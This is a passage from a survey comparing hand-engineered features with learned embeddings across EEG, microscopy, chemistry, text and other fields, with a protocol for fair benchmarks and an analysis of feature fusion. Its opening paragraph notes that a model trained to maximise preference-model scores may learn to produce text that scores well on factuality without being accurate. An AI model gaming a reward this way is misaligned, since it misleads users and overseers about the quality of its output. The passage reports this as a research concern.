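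Sometimes a feature's name makes it hard to understand. One of the ten most influential inputs in Barlier and Skrlj's model of programming questions is called "framework magic dependency". The child-welfare screeners who struggled with "role of child is sibling is FALSE" would probably find that name no clearer.

Even when features are well named and accurately scored, the scores themselves remain unexplained. A person can see, for example, that a preference model chose a response for its factuality, but not why the language model gave it a high factuality score. This matters most when developers train another model to obtain high scores, because that model may learn to write text that scores well on factuality without being accurate. Go and colleagues found that named features reduced this kind of exploitation, but they tested this only by selecting among existing responses, not by training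 a model against the scores.

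## What makes such comparisons misleading?

A gap in accuracy between hand-engineered features and an embedding may come from the baseline, the test data, the predictor or the amount of tuning rather than from the representations. Such errors can favour either the network or the features. For example, Liu and colleagues used only a power spectrum as their hand-engineered baseline for sleep, which probably exaggerated the networks' lead.

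### Weak baselines

A weak baseline makes the network look better by comparison. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five pretrained EEG networks on six tasks, including detecting seizures and diagnosing dementia. Zare kept the networks frozen and used a simple probe to make each prediction. Four negative controls then tested whether a network might score well for reasons other than useful pretraining.

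One control was a stronger set of hand-engineered features. The simple set contained relative band powers, entropy and a few measures of how strongly and quickly the signal varies. The extended set added measures such as how closely pairs of electrodes vary together. On distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, a network called REVE had an AUROC of 0.828. It would have appeared more accurate than hand-engineered features if compared only with the simple set (0.806), but the extended set scored higher (0.835).

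The extended feature set scored lower than the simple one on three of the five tasks where Zare tried both with the same logistic regression. A fair baseline therefore uses whichever set does better on validation data, which researchers use to choose settings and keep separate from the final test data.

### Random weights and scrambled labels

An untrained network can still produce useful features, because its random filters respond differently to fast and slow waves. Zare therefore replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the same probe on the output. Without this control, a comparison attributes the architecture's contribution to pretraining, which again favours the learned representation.

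| Task (AUROC) | Simple features | Extended features | Pretrained network | Same network, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.793 (REVE) | 0.691 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.836 (BIOT) | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.767 (REVE) | 0.574 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.570 (REVE) | 0.667 |

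Pretraining helped REVE a great deal on seizures and on telling the two dementias apart. It had no measurable effect on BIOT's performance on Alzheimer's disease, and on the last task REVE did better with random weights than with pretrained ones.

The third control was to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If a probe still scores well with meaningless labels, something is wrong with the test, such as information leaking from the training data. On seizures, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.502 over 100 shuffles, and no shuffle reached the 0.793 it scored with the real labels. The probe had therefore learned something about seizures, but not necessarily more than hand-engineered features could provide.

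The last control is for networks that researchers train further on labelled data. Zare adapted REVE to Western recordings, once with correct labels and once with scrambled ones, and then tested both versions on Korean recordings. On a two-way version of the Korean task, REVE scored 0.840 with correct labels and 0.839 with scrambled ones. If the network had learned something transferable from the labels, the correct ones should have helped. However, the two versions trained for different lengths of time, so this is only weak evidence that the labels made no difference.

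### Seizures and dementia

REVE's clearest success was on seizures, in recordings from 23 children with epilepsy, where it led the simple features by 9.3 points. Its lead fell to 5.38 points (95% interval −0.36 to 11.22) against boosted trees on the extended features, which scored 0.739. This interval includes zero, but the data don't show that the two methods are tied, because they are as compatible with an advantage of 11 points as with none.

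The data preparation makes this result even less certain. Zare rescaled every four-second segment to the same scale, which removed information about the signal's amplitude. Seizures can produce unusually large waves, so a feature that measures amplitude might have made the baseline stronger. REVE was also at a disadvantage, because it takes electrode positions as input, and for 12 of the 18 channels the position it received matched neither of the electrodes involved.

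BIOT scored 0.875 on seizures, higher than REVE, but its developers had included the seizure dataset in its pretraining. Such overlap favours the network because the test recordings were part of its training data. Zare therefore excluded BIOT from the seizure comparison.

Hand-engineered features did best on the Korean task, which was to sort 1,187 recordings into normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. They scored 0.734, while the five networks scored between 0.527 and 0.677. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so recordings of the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. On 172 test recordings that the dataset's makers had marked as free of this overlap, the hand-engineered features still scored higher than REVE, 0.717 to 0.565.

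The units of the signal are a more serious problem. Zare standardised the signals in the other tasks, but gave the frozen networks the Korean signals in volts. A brain wave of 50 microvolts becomes 0.00005, which is close to zero for a network designed for values around 1. Relative band powers don't depend on units, so this mistake probably favoured the features. Zare's adaptation results also suggest this. A version of REVE that was trained on scrambled labels but received the signals in microvolts scored 0.704 on the three-way task, far above the frozen network's 0.57, although its classifier also differed. That is still below the features' 0.734, so the features may well be better here, but probably by much less than the main comparison suggests.

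No network met all of Zare's conditions for a real advantage on any of the six tasks. The network had to beat the better feature set by a margin whose interval excluded zero, without having seen similar data in pretraining, and it had to pass the controls with random weights and shuffled labels. Zare wrote these conditions after seeing the results, and they apply only to claims in favour of networks. Failing them leaves a network's advantage unproven but doesn't show that the features are as good.

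### Recognising the dataset instead of the disease

Zare also trained a probe to predict whether a recording came from the Korean dataset or a Western one. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 with all five networks. With shuffled labels the average was about 0.5, so the method itself didn't produce the perfect score. The datasets differ in equipment, preparation and patients, and the test can't show which of these the networks picked up. Restricting the frequencies and standardising every segment barely changed REVE's score, so differences in units alone don't explain it.

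When researchers pool data from several hospitals, a model can score well by identifying the hospital rather than the disease. Suppose two hospitals contribute the same number of recordings, and 90% of the recordings from one and 10% from the other are from patients with dementia. A model that identifies only the hospital will then have an AUROC of 0.90. Zare trained and tested each diagnostic probe within a single dataset, so this shortcut didn't inflate the scores above.

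Zare didn't report the same test for hand-engineered features, which may identify the dataset just as easily, so the result doesn't show that embeddings are more prone to this shortcut. A perfect score also doesn't mean that the dataset is the main thing an embedding represents. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026), a companion paper that uses some of the same data, makes this distinction explicitly.

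### When a benchmark barely separates good features from bad ones

A test that can't distinguish strong representations from weak ones favours the weaker ones. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests in microscopy. One benchmark contains images of cells with one of 736 genes switched off. If two genes work together, switching off either should change the cells in similar ways. The score is the share of known related gene pairs that rank among the 5% most similar pairs, so a random ranking would score 0.05.

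| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 0.16 |
| Hand-engineered cell features (CellProfiler) | 0.17 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 |
| Pretrained network (OpenPhenom) | 0.20 |

The pixel statistics are the mean, spread and skewness of the brightness in each colour channel. They don't capture cell shape, whereas CellProfiler measures the shape, texture and arrangement of cells. If a study reported only CellProfiler and OpenPhenom, readers could conclude that hand-engineered features nearly match pretraining. With all four rows, it is more plausible that neither improves much on brightness statistics and random filters for this task. The scores also varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between subsets of the data, so even their order is uncertain.

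Scores above 0.20 are possible, since two networks pretrained on large private collections of similar images reached about 1.5 times the recall of the other methods. The benchmark can therefore detect a better representation, and the near-tie is partly due to OpenPhenom being a fairly weak network for this task.

Other tasks in the paper separate the methods much more clearly. In one, models predicted gene activity from tissue images and were scored by the correlation between predicted and measured activity. For kidney cancer, counting the cells gave a correlation of 0.11, the best untrained network 0.12 and the best pretrained network 0.37. For prostate cancer, counting the cells gave 0.37 and the best pretrained network 0.49. Readers therefore need the simple baseline to know that 0.37 is an impressive result for kidney cancer but a trivial one for prostate cancer.

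### Unequal size and unsuitable predictors

Using the same predictor for both representations can mislead, because the predictor may suit one of them better. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (Kulczykowski and Łabędzki, 2026) compared an ECFP fingerprint of 2,048 positions with an embedding of 128 numbers for predicting which of about 41,000 molecules inhibit HIV. With a random forest as the predictor, the AUROC was 0.807 for the fingerprint and 0.788 for the embedding.

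At each split in a tree, a random forest considers only a random sample of the features, and the sample size is usually the square root of the total number of features. That is about 45 of the 2,048 fingerprint positions but only 11 of the 128 embedding coordinates. If a tenth of the features in each set are useful, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one useful fingerprint position, but only about a 70% chance of including a useful embedding coordinate.

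Forests also split on one column at a time, like the boosted trees in the study of verb tense, and this suits embeddings poorly. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki rotated the axes of the embedding, which keeps all of its information, but the forest's AUROC on the test molecules fell by 0.029.

In the next comparison, both representations had a width of 128. The fingerprint scored higher on the validation molecules (0.799 to 0.782), but the embedding scored higher on the test molecules (0.788 to 0.759). The test molecules have different core structures from the others, and the embedding generalized better to them.

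Equal width isn't automatically fair either. Squeezing a fingerprint from 2,048 positions into 128 makes many more unrelated fragments share a position. On the validation molecules, the fingerprint kept improving up to about 1,024 positions, where it reached 0.839, while the embedding stopped improving at about 16 coordinates. So the fingerprint's extra width is a real advantage for someone who wants the best predictions, but it isn't evidence that each of its columns is more informative. (The two also turned out to be complementary.)

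A linear predictor can have the opposite bias. The same study used logistic regression to predict which molecules kill a species of bacteria. So few molecules work that guessing gives an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.01. Logistic regression scored 0.159 with the embedding and 0.112 with 217 hand-engineered chemical descriptors, but a group of random forests using the same descriptors scored 0.339. The descriptors contained much more information than the linear model could use, so a study with only linear probes would have wrongly favoured the embedding.

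Linear probes can underestimate embeddings too. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares a tuned linear probe with classifiers that a language model wrote for the same frozen network. The language model's classifiers were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with 512 labels and 3.7 points more accurate with 8,192. The researchers measured these gains on the datasets they used to develop the method, so the gains may be smaller on other datasets.

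### Frozen networks that could have learned more

Freezing a network usually favours hand-engineered features, because the network can't adapt to the task. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark of satellite images, treats a linear probe on the frozen network as a measure of what the pretrained representation already contains, and fine-tuning as a measure of how well the network can adapt. Testing only a frozen network is therefore the wrong comparison for deciding whether to use features or a network in practice.

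The effect of freezing a network instead of fine-tuning it depends on the network. In *Now We Know?* (2026), fine-tuning raised the score of one satellite-image network, TerraMind, by one to eight points. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. Another network, THOR, usually gained two to five points, but when it divided images into very small patches, fine-tuning raised its score from 0.642 to 0.873. With large patches, fine-tuning sometimes lowered THOR's score.

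Evidence on fine-tuning for EEG is mixed. It mattered a good deal in *OmniEEG-Bench*, but in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), it changed the score by no more than one point in 10 of 12 comparisons. On the HIV task, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki's fine-tuned network scored 0.722, while a random forest on the frozen embedding scored 0.788. Fine-tuning should therefore be tested, since it doesn't always improve results.

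*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful way to report all the settings together:

(frozen score − random-weights score) / (fine-tuned score − random-weights score).

If a network scores 0.60 with random weights, 0.75 frozen and 0.80 fine-tuned, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that pretraining supplied three quarters of the network's total gain before fine-tuning. The ratio makes sense only if fine-tuning clearly beats random weights. The HIV result shows that the ratio can exceed 1 when the frozen network has a better predictor.

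### Unequal tuning and lucky splits

Researchers tend to put more effort into the methods they propose than into the baselines they compare them with. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) examined this for image classification with as few as 50 training images per class. With careful tuning, the standard baseline scored clearly higher than it had in earlier papers. The methods those papers had proposed improved much less when retuned, presumably because their inventors had already tuned them well.

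Those proposed methods were neural networks, but people who favor simple features have the same incentive. They may spend months refining their formulas and then run a network once with its default settings. Wang and Barr, for example, used their test datasets to choose features, whereas Van Der Donckt and colleagues tuned no settings.

Choosing settings by their test scores makes the problem worse. Suppose someone tries 20 equally accurate versions of a feature set, and chance moves each test score independently by about one point. The best of the 20 will appear about 1.9 points better than it really is. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found that this kind of selection, together with unequal computing time, inflated comparisons between programs that build models automatically. The time budget was a strict limit for two of the systems, but the authors' own system could run past it.

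*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) plots accuracy against the number of settings tried, so readers can compare two methods after the same amount of tuning. The paper ran about 400 random settings per dataset, chose the best on validation data after each number of trials, and repeated this with the trials in 15 random orders.

A processing choice that looks minor can also reverse a result. Svatko and colleagues classified breast tissue with a pathology network and with simple measurements of cell nuclei. With image patches 448 pixels wide, the measurements led by 57.0 to 48.2 on macro-F1 (multiplied by 100). With patches 896 pixels wide, the network led by 75.7 to 58.0. The larger patches excluded some small images, so the two test sets weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain the network's gain of more than 27 points.

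Relying on a single choice of test data can mislead in either direction. On the bacteria task, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki found that pretraining improved their fine-tuned network by 0.041, with a p-value of 0.010. When they repeated the experiment with four other ways of dividing the molecules, the effect ranged from −0.033 to +0.054, and the pooled estimate of +0.013 was not statistically significant.

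### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Decide whether the aim is to compare representations or complete systems. For representations, use the same predictors on both. For complete systems, let each side use its best predictor, and fine-tune the network.
2. Divide the data by person, hospital or molecular structure, and repeat the test on several such divisions. Check that the network's pretraining data don't include the test data.
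3. Give both sides the same channels and the same information, including amplitude, in the units each method expects.
4. Ask a specialist which features belong in the baseline. Try at least one linear and one nonlinear predictor on each representation, and let each have its own best width.
5. Allow both sides the same number of tuning trials, and make every choice on validation data.
6. Add a trivial baseline, such as average brightness or signal power, and the same network with random weights. Repeat the test with shuffled labels.
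7. Report the difference between the two methods on the same people or molecules, with an interval. Before looking at the results, state the smallest difference that would matter, as Praski and colleagues did for molecules. An interval that includes zero supports a tie only if it also excludes differences of that size.

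## Does combining hand-engineered and learned features help?

Combining hand-engineered features and an embedding in one predictor (fusion) usually improves accuracy slightly. The improvement is largest when the hand-engineered features measure something the embedding leaves out.

### Ways to combine them

The simplest method is to join the two vectors. If the embedding z has 512 numbers and the feature list g has 20, the predictor receives [z, g], a list of 532 numbers.

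Another method is to train one model on z and another on g, and average their predictions. If one model puts a patient's risk at 70% and the other at 50%, the combined estimate is 60%. Averaging can help even when neither input contains information the other lacks, because it cancels some of the models' errors. If both models' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2, which is a 20% reduction when ρ is 0.6. Averaging two different networks can bring the same benefit. In *Automatic Readability Assessment of German Sentences with Transformer Ensembles* (2022), a mixture of two kinds of language model predicted readability better than the same number of models of one kind. A gain from averaging is therefore weak evidence that hand-engineered features add information.

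Researchers can also feed hand-engineered features into the network itself. In *Learning Syntactic Dense Embedding with Correlation Graph for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned a vector for each linguistic feature, using a graph of correlations so that related features got similar vectors. Adding these vectors to BERT gave significantly better predictions than BERT alone in experiments on six datasets.

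### Measuring the gain

The gain from adding features g to an embedding z is the drop in held-out loss:

gain = L(z, y) − L([z, g], y).

L(z, y) is the average loss of a predictor trained on z alone, and L([z, g], y) is that of the same kind of predictor trained on z and g. Higher is better for accuracy and AUROC, so for these the gain is the score with both inputs minus the score with z alone. If the loss is −log p, the gain estimates how much usable information g adds to z for that kind of predictor.

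The measured gain can be negative because extra inputs can increase estimation error. The formula also does not include how well the hand-engineered features g predict on their own. If they score as high as the combination, the embedding is unnecessary.

Gains are often small, so it matters how researchers test them. Sen and colleagues joined their 1,281 hand-engineered image features to the embedding of their fine-tuned network, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.43% to 93.10%, a net gain of 67 correct predictions on 10,000 test images. If the combined model corrected 200 of the network's mistakes and made 133 new ones, that gain would be about 3.7 times its standard error. If it corrected 700 and made 633 new ones, the same gain would be only about 1.8 times its standard error. Both cases give the same accuracy figures, so a researcher has to compare the models' predictions image by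 image to tell them apart.

A paired bootstrap does the same for measures such as AUROC. It repeatedly samples the test cases with replacement, scores both models on each sample and records the difference. Cases that are hard for both models lower both scores, so their effect on the difference mostly cancels out.

### Searching for what an embedding leaves out

Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery*, built a system that searches for features with a high gain. It works on sequences of events, such as a bank customer's card payments. A frozen network turns each customer's history into an embedding, and a language model then proposes features in five rounds:

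1. The language model reads raw transactions and feedback from earlier rounds, and writes program code for new features, such as the number of payments in the last 30 days. If the code fails to run, the language model tries to fix it.
2. The system computes an alignment score, which is the R² of boosted trees that predict the embedding from the new features. A high score means that the features describe something the embedding already contains.
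3. It computes a utility score, which is the gain defined above.
4. The language model receives both scores, along with a ranking of how much the predictor relied on each feature, and uses them to propose the next features.

A feature with high alignment but almost no gain helps people understand the embedding. A feature with a positive gain complements the embedding, and the system keeps the features with the highest gains for the final predictor.

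The table gives results with CoLES, a network trained on unlabelled transactions to tell customers apart. Churn means a customer leaves the bank. Featuretools is a program that applies a fixed list of operations, such as sums and counts. CAAFE is an earlier method in which a language model writes features for tabular data.

| Input | Age (accuracy) | Gender (AUROC) | Churn, Rosbank (AUROC) | Churn, DataFusion (AUROC) |
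|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLES embedding alone | 0.645 | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.738 |
| With plain aggregate features | 0.649 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.740 |
| With Featuretools | 0.644 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.760 |
| With Featuretools and CAAFE | 0.641 | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.762 |
| With discovered features | 0.649 | 0.898 | 0.872 | 0.781 |
| Approximate standard deviation | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The discovered features raised AUROC for Rosbank churn by 0.037, about seven standard deviations. Accuracy in predicting age rose by 0.004, which could easily be chance, and plain aggregate features did just as well. Those aggregates slightly lowered the Rosbank score, so adding readable features doesn't always help.

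Featuretools, which uses no language model, achieved about three quarters of the gain on Rosbank, and CAAFE came within 0.002 of the new system's final score. The new system made a clearer difference on DataFusion, where it beat CAAFE by 0.019. It also needs a capable language model. Sakhno and colleagues tried four on Rosbank. The score stayed at 0.835 with the smallest and was 0.856 and 0.859 with the next two, both lower than with Featuretools.

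The size of the Rosbank gain is also less certain than the small standard deviation suggests. On the validation customers, AUROC rose only about half as much, from 0.821 to 0.840.

Sakhno and colleagues don't report how well the discovered features predict without an embedding. The features may account for most of the combined performance, since three different embeddings scored between 0.798 and 0.849 on Rosbank by themselves, but between 0.865 and 0.872 after the system added features.

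### Blind spots

To find out what each embedding lacked, Sakhno and colleagues tried to predict 43 features from it. For CoLES, R² was 0.897 for features of customer activity and 0.816 for spending categories, but only 0.451 for amounts and 0.327 for timing. The embedding from NTP, a network trained to predict the next transaction, had different gaps, with an R² of 0.942 for activity and 0.272 for categories.

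The weakness in timing probably explains much of the gain in predicting churn. The most useful discovered features included the time between a customer's first and last transaction and the number of recent payments, and customers who are about to leave may well pay less often.

The researchers then changed how CoLES receives amounts and times. The R² for timing rose from 0.327 to 0.608, while the R² for categories fell from 0.816 to 0.687. Churn AUROC without any added features rose to 0.845. The improved embedding thus recovered 0.010 of the 0.037 AUROC that the discovered features had added.

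### Smaller gains on images and text

Most other reported gains are smaller, and some have more than one possible cause. On CIFAR-10, Sen and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with a support vector machine when they added the hand-engineered features. They didn't test the same classifier on the embedding alone, so part of the 0.67-point gain may come from the new classifier. They also present the combination as a quick improvement because the new classifier took 313 seconds to train, compared with 23,054 seconds for fine-tuning the network. But the combined model uses the fine-tuned network's embedding, so it requires both the fine-tuning and the classifier training.

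In *Hybrid Deep Learning and Handcrafted Feature Fusion for Mammographic Breast Cancer Classification*, Tschuchnig, Gadermayr and Djemal (2025) raised AUROC on mammograms from 0.781 to 0.796 by adding hand-engineered features and the embedding of a second network, DINOv2, to the original network. The 0.015 gain therefore doesn't come from the hand-engineered features alone.

In Cleveland and Bearman's study of tense, the hand-engineered features were more accurate than the embeddings. Adding Sentence-BERT embeddings to the features raised accuracy from 91.1% to 91.7%, and adding Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings instead raised it to 93.1%. The accuracy of the features alone had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the five cross-validation folds, so the 0.6-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. The two-point gain is more promising and suggests that a weaker representation can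 still contain information that a stronger one lacks.

### Fingerprints and molecular embeddings

Kulczykowski and Łabędzki provide better evidence that the two kinds of input complement each other, because they tested several other explanations. They combined the ECFP fingerprint and the frozen embedding from their HIV task, again using a random forest.

Joining a 2,048-position fingerprint to all 128 embedding coordinates doesn't work well because the forest's random sample of columns at each split includes only about three from the embedding. The researchers therefore shortened the fingerprint to 1,024 positions and compressed the embedding to the 32 combinations of coordinates that varied most in the training data.

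| Input (AUROC) | Validation molecules | Test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, 32 numbers | 0.769 | 0.789 |
| Fingerprint, 1,024 positions | 0.845 | 0.803 |
| Fingerprint and 32 embedding numbers | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Fingerprint and 64 embedding numbers | 0.831 | 0.811 |
| Fingerprint and 32 numbers from an untrained network | 0.836 | 0.800 |

Adding the embedding to the fingerprint raised the test score by 0.027, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.054 from a paired bootstrap. Adding the same number of columns from an untrained network didn't raise the score, so the gain came from what the network learned in pretraining. Keeping 64 embedding columns instead of 32 removed most of the gain, probably because the extra columns were mainly noise.

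Only 130 of the test molecules inhibit HIV, so each AUROC by itself is uncertain by roughly 0.05 in either direction. Detecting a difference of 0.027 therefore required a paired comparison rather than separate intervals.

On the validation molecules, the combination scored only 0.002 better than the fingerprint. From validation to test, the fingerprint's score fell by 0.042 and the combination's by 0.017, so the embedding seems to help mainly with unfamiliar core structures. A researcher who looked only at the validation scores would therefore see almost no reason to add the embedding. The result comes from one dataset and one way of dividing it.

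*Predicting occult lymph node metastasis in solid-predominantly invasive lung adenocarcinoma* found a similar pattern when using lung scans to predict whether cancer had spread undetected to the lymph nodes. On the internal validation set, radiomics features had an AUROC of 0.810, and combining them with a network gave 0.813. On two independent test sets, the combination's AUROC was 0.041 and 0.049 higher than that of the better single input. The network was the better single input on one test set and radiomics on the other, so the combination also avoided the risk of choosing the wrong one.

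The method of combining the features made less difference. Joining the vectors directly gave an average AUROC of 0.754, while three versions that first converted the radiomics features to the embedding's length gave between 0.736 and 0.740, with standard deviations of about 0.018.

### Do gains shrink as training data grow?

With enough examples, a fine-tuned network could learn to compute any useful feature of its input, so the gain from adding hand-engineered features of that input should shrink towards zero. Added features can still help if they contain information that a frozen network has discarded or that was never in the network's input, because more labels can't supply that information.

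Readability assessment, which predicts how difficult a text is, fits this account fairly well. In *Linguistic Features for Readability Assessment*, Deutsch, Jasbi and Shieber (2020) found, on two large collections of texts, that adding linguistic features didn't improve on the best networks when there was enough training data. However, they gave the combined classifier only the network's final predicted level, without its confidence, so the classifier couldn't easily learn when the features should override the network's prediction.

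*Pushing on Text Readability Assessment* (Lee, Jang and Lee, 2021) combined 255 linguistic features with several neural networks and found that the features helped on smaller datasets. Its best-known result is 99% accuracy on OneStopEnglish, a collection of 567 texts at three reading levels, using RoBERTa and a random forest. Lee and colleagues describe this as 20.3% better than the previous record, which other researchers had set with an older system, so the gain reflects a better network as well as the added features.

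In *BERT Embeddings for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Imperial (2021) combined linguistic features with frozen BERT embeddings on three small collections. The table shows the best F1 score among three classifiers.

| Collection | Texts | Features | BERT embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStopEnglish | 567 | 0.691 | 0.620 | 0.732 |
| Filipino story books | 265 | 0.423 | 0.505 | 0.571 |
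| US school texts | 168 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.893 |

The combination beat the better single input by 0.04 to 0.07 on each collection. These estimates are noisy, since a difference of 0.05 on 168 texts is only eight or nine texts. Even the combination scored far below the 99% that Lee and colleagues reached on OneStopEnglish with a fine-tuned network. The choice and training of the network probably mattered much more there than adding features.

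Imperial also removed the features that describe grammar and vocabulary. The best combined score fell by 0.024 on the school texts and 0.064 on the story books, but rose by 0.012 on OneStopEnglish. Because a significance test found no overall difference, Imperial concluded that BERT embeddings can fully substitute for these features. This conclusion is too strong for so few scores, especially given the drop on the story books.

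In music emotion recognition, combining hand-engineered and learned features still helped when the dataset was larger. Earlier work had found that the combination classified the emotion of 900 audio clips better than either type of feature alone. Lima Louro, Redinho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Music Emotion Recognition by Leveraging Handcrafted and Learned Features*, repeated the comparison on 3,554 clips, and the combination was again best, with an F1 of 77.62%. But 3,554 clips is still a small dataset for training a neural network, so the result doesn't show whether the gain would persist with much more data.

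Hand-engineered features can help when they add outside information. In *Predicting Contextual Informativeness for Vocabulary Learning using Deep Learning*, Wu and Kapelner (2026) predicted how well a passage helps a student understand a new word. They used 67,807 passages with human ratings and tested on words absent from training. Adding 615 hand-engineered features to a fine-tuned network raised R² from 0.38 to 0.42. Some of these features count how often phrases occur in Google's collection of books, which a network can't calculate from a single passage.

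The practical benefit was less clear. When the system rejected about 70% of the good passages, adding the features raised the ratio of good to bad passages it accepted from 407 to 440. This increase appears, from the paper's figures, to come from accepting 21 bad passages instead of 23. A summary measure across all cut-offs fell slightly, from 308 to 301. Wu and Kapelner conclude that computing the features is probably not worth the effort in a working system.

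The bank data illustrate the exception for frozen networks. The gain for CoLES was 0.037 on Rosbank, which has about 5,000 labelled customers, and 0.043 on DataFusion, which has 64,000. In a private dataset with millions of customers, the discovered features still raised age accuracy from 0.743 to 0.756 and reduced the error of a financial forecast by 3.9%. These datasets differ in more than size, so they can't show exactly how the gain changes with more data, but the gain can persist in a large dataset.

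### Stockfish

Chess has almost unlimited training data because programs can generate new positions themselves. A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with an evaluation, a number that estimates which side is better. For years, the engine Stockfish calculated this number with a hand-written formula that had terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and much else.

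In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the chess engine. Early versions of the network learned from scores that the engine had calculated by searching ahead with its hand-written evaluation formula. For a time, Stockfish used the formula for positions where one side was far ahead in material and the network for most others. The formula was less accurate but faster, so using it in nearly decided positions left more time to search.

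The developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023, when it made up about a quarter of the engine's code. They estimated that this lowered the engine's chess rating by about 2 Elo points, which reduces the expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 49.7%. They had also hoped that parts of the formula might become useful inputs to the network, but none did.

The theory predicts this for a network with plenty of data and access to the whole position. But Stockfish is an imperfect test of fusion, because it switched between two evaluations instead of giving both to one predictor. The hand-written formula's remaining benefit was speed rather than information that the network lacked. People also still design the network's inputs, which describe where the pieces stand relative to the king.

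### What fusion costs in interpretability

Adding an embedding to readable features makes the whole model harder to interpret, including the weights on the readable features. Suppose a logistic regression on brain-wave powers gives delta power a weight of 1, and someone adds an embedding with a coordinate that happens to equal delta power. Weights of 1 and 0 on the two inputs, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all give the same predictions, so the weight on delta power no longer shows how much delta power matters. Real embeddings usually spread such information over many coordinates, which makes the overlap harder to notice.

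One way to limit the loss of interpretability is to fit a readable model f to the hand-engineered features g first, then train a second model h on the embedding z to correct f's errors. The prediction becomes f(g) + h(z). The first term keeps its original meaning, and the size of the second shows how much the embedding changed a particular prediction, though not why.

Whether to include the embedding depends on L(g, y) − L([z, g], y), the accuracy lost by using only the readable features. In classifying sentences by tense, this difference was 0.6 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on the embedding. A researcher who needs to explain each classification could reasonably accept either.

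## How much information do the two kinds of feature share?

Adding hand-engineered features to an embedding usually improves predictive accuracy only a little, which suggests that the embedding already contains much of the information in those features. Researchers have tried to measure this overlap directly, but they don't all define it the same way.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Can a simple model read the feature from the embedding? | Probing: predict the feature from the embedding |
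| Does the network rely on the feature? | Erasure: remove the feature inside the network and see how far its score falls |
| Can the features match the network's accuracy? | Substitute classifier: train a readable model on the features alone |
| What does each know about the target that the other doesn't? | Partial information decomposition |

The answers can differ. A network can contain a feature and ignore it, and features can match a network's accuracy by using different information.

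*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) addresses the first three questions for the same networks. The audit covers three EEG foundation models (LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain), five tasks and 63 hand-engineered features, a total of 945 combinations. The tasks are detecting depression, detecting seizures, telling mental arithmetic from rest, staging sleep, and classifying recordings from TUSL, a small collection, into types such as seizures and abnormally slow activity. The features include band energies, measures of irregularity and correlations between electrodes.

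### Reading features from a network

For each combination, the researchers reduced every layer of the network to 200 numbers per recording, then trained a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the feature from those numbers. They chose the best layer on validation data as a precaution against inflated results. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) found in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* that choosing the layer by its test score raised the best layer's result by 0.034 on average.

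A feature counted as encoded if the regression's R² was at least 0.04, was at least 0.01 higher than with shuffled or random targets, and met two smaller conditions. By this standard, the networks encoded the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations, or 89.6%. An R² of 0.04 is a low threshold because it leaves 96% of the feature's variance unexplained. The evidence is much stronger for the frequency features, which had a median R² between 0.7 and 0.85.

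Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) explain in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* that CBraMod and CSBrain receive the strength of each frequency through a separate pathway, and that LaBraM's training targets come from a component that learned to reproduce the amplitude and phase of each frequency. These designs are hard to reconcile with the audit's description of the networks as having no built-in bias towards hand-engineered features. It would be surprising if such networks didn't encode band energies. The audit also has no untrained networks for comparison. Jeon and colleagues found that random weights matched or beat pretrained ones for half of their models on sleep and emotion, so some of the encoding may come from the architecture.

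A linear probe detects only information that a linear model can use, so it can miss a feature that is present, just as a linear classifier on raw samples misses a difference in power. A more flexible probe might find the feature, but a sufficiently flexible one could also compute all 63 features from the raw recording, so its success would be little evidence of what the network has learned.

### Muscle signals and music

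In *Interpreting Deep Learning Features for Myoelectric Control*, Côté-Allard, Campbell and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise 11 hand gestures from the muscle signals of 22 people. They then mapped the learned features against 79 hand-engineered ones, placing features that behave alike in the same node. The two kinds mostly occupied separate parts of the map, and no node contained both a learned feature and a hand-engineered frequency feature.

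Yet a regression could predict the frequency features from the network's features, most accurately from those in its middle layers. The map compares features one at a time, so it misses information that a network spreads over many features.

Other methods compare whole sets of features. For example, *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) uses canonical correlation to compare a network's representation of tumours with radiomics features. This method weights and sums the features in each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. A high correlation means that the sets share at least one pattern, but the rest of their contents may be unrelated.

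Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes all the columns into account. Let X and Y be the two sets of features, with one row per example and each column's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

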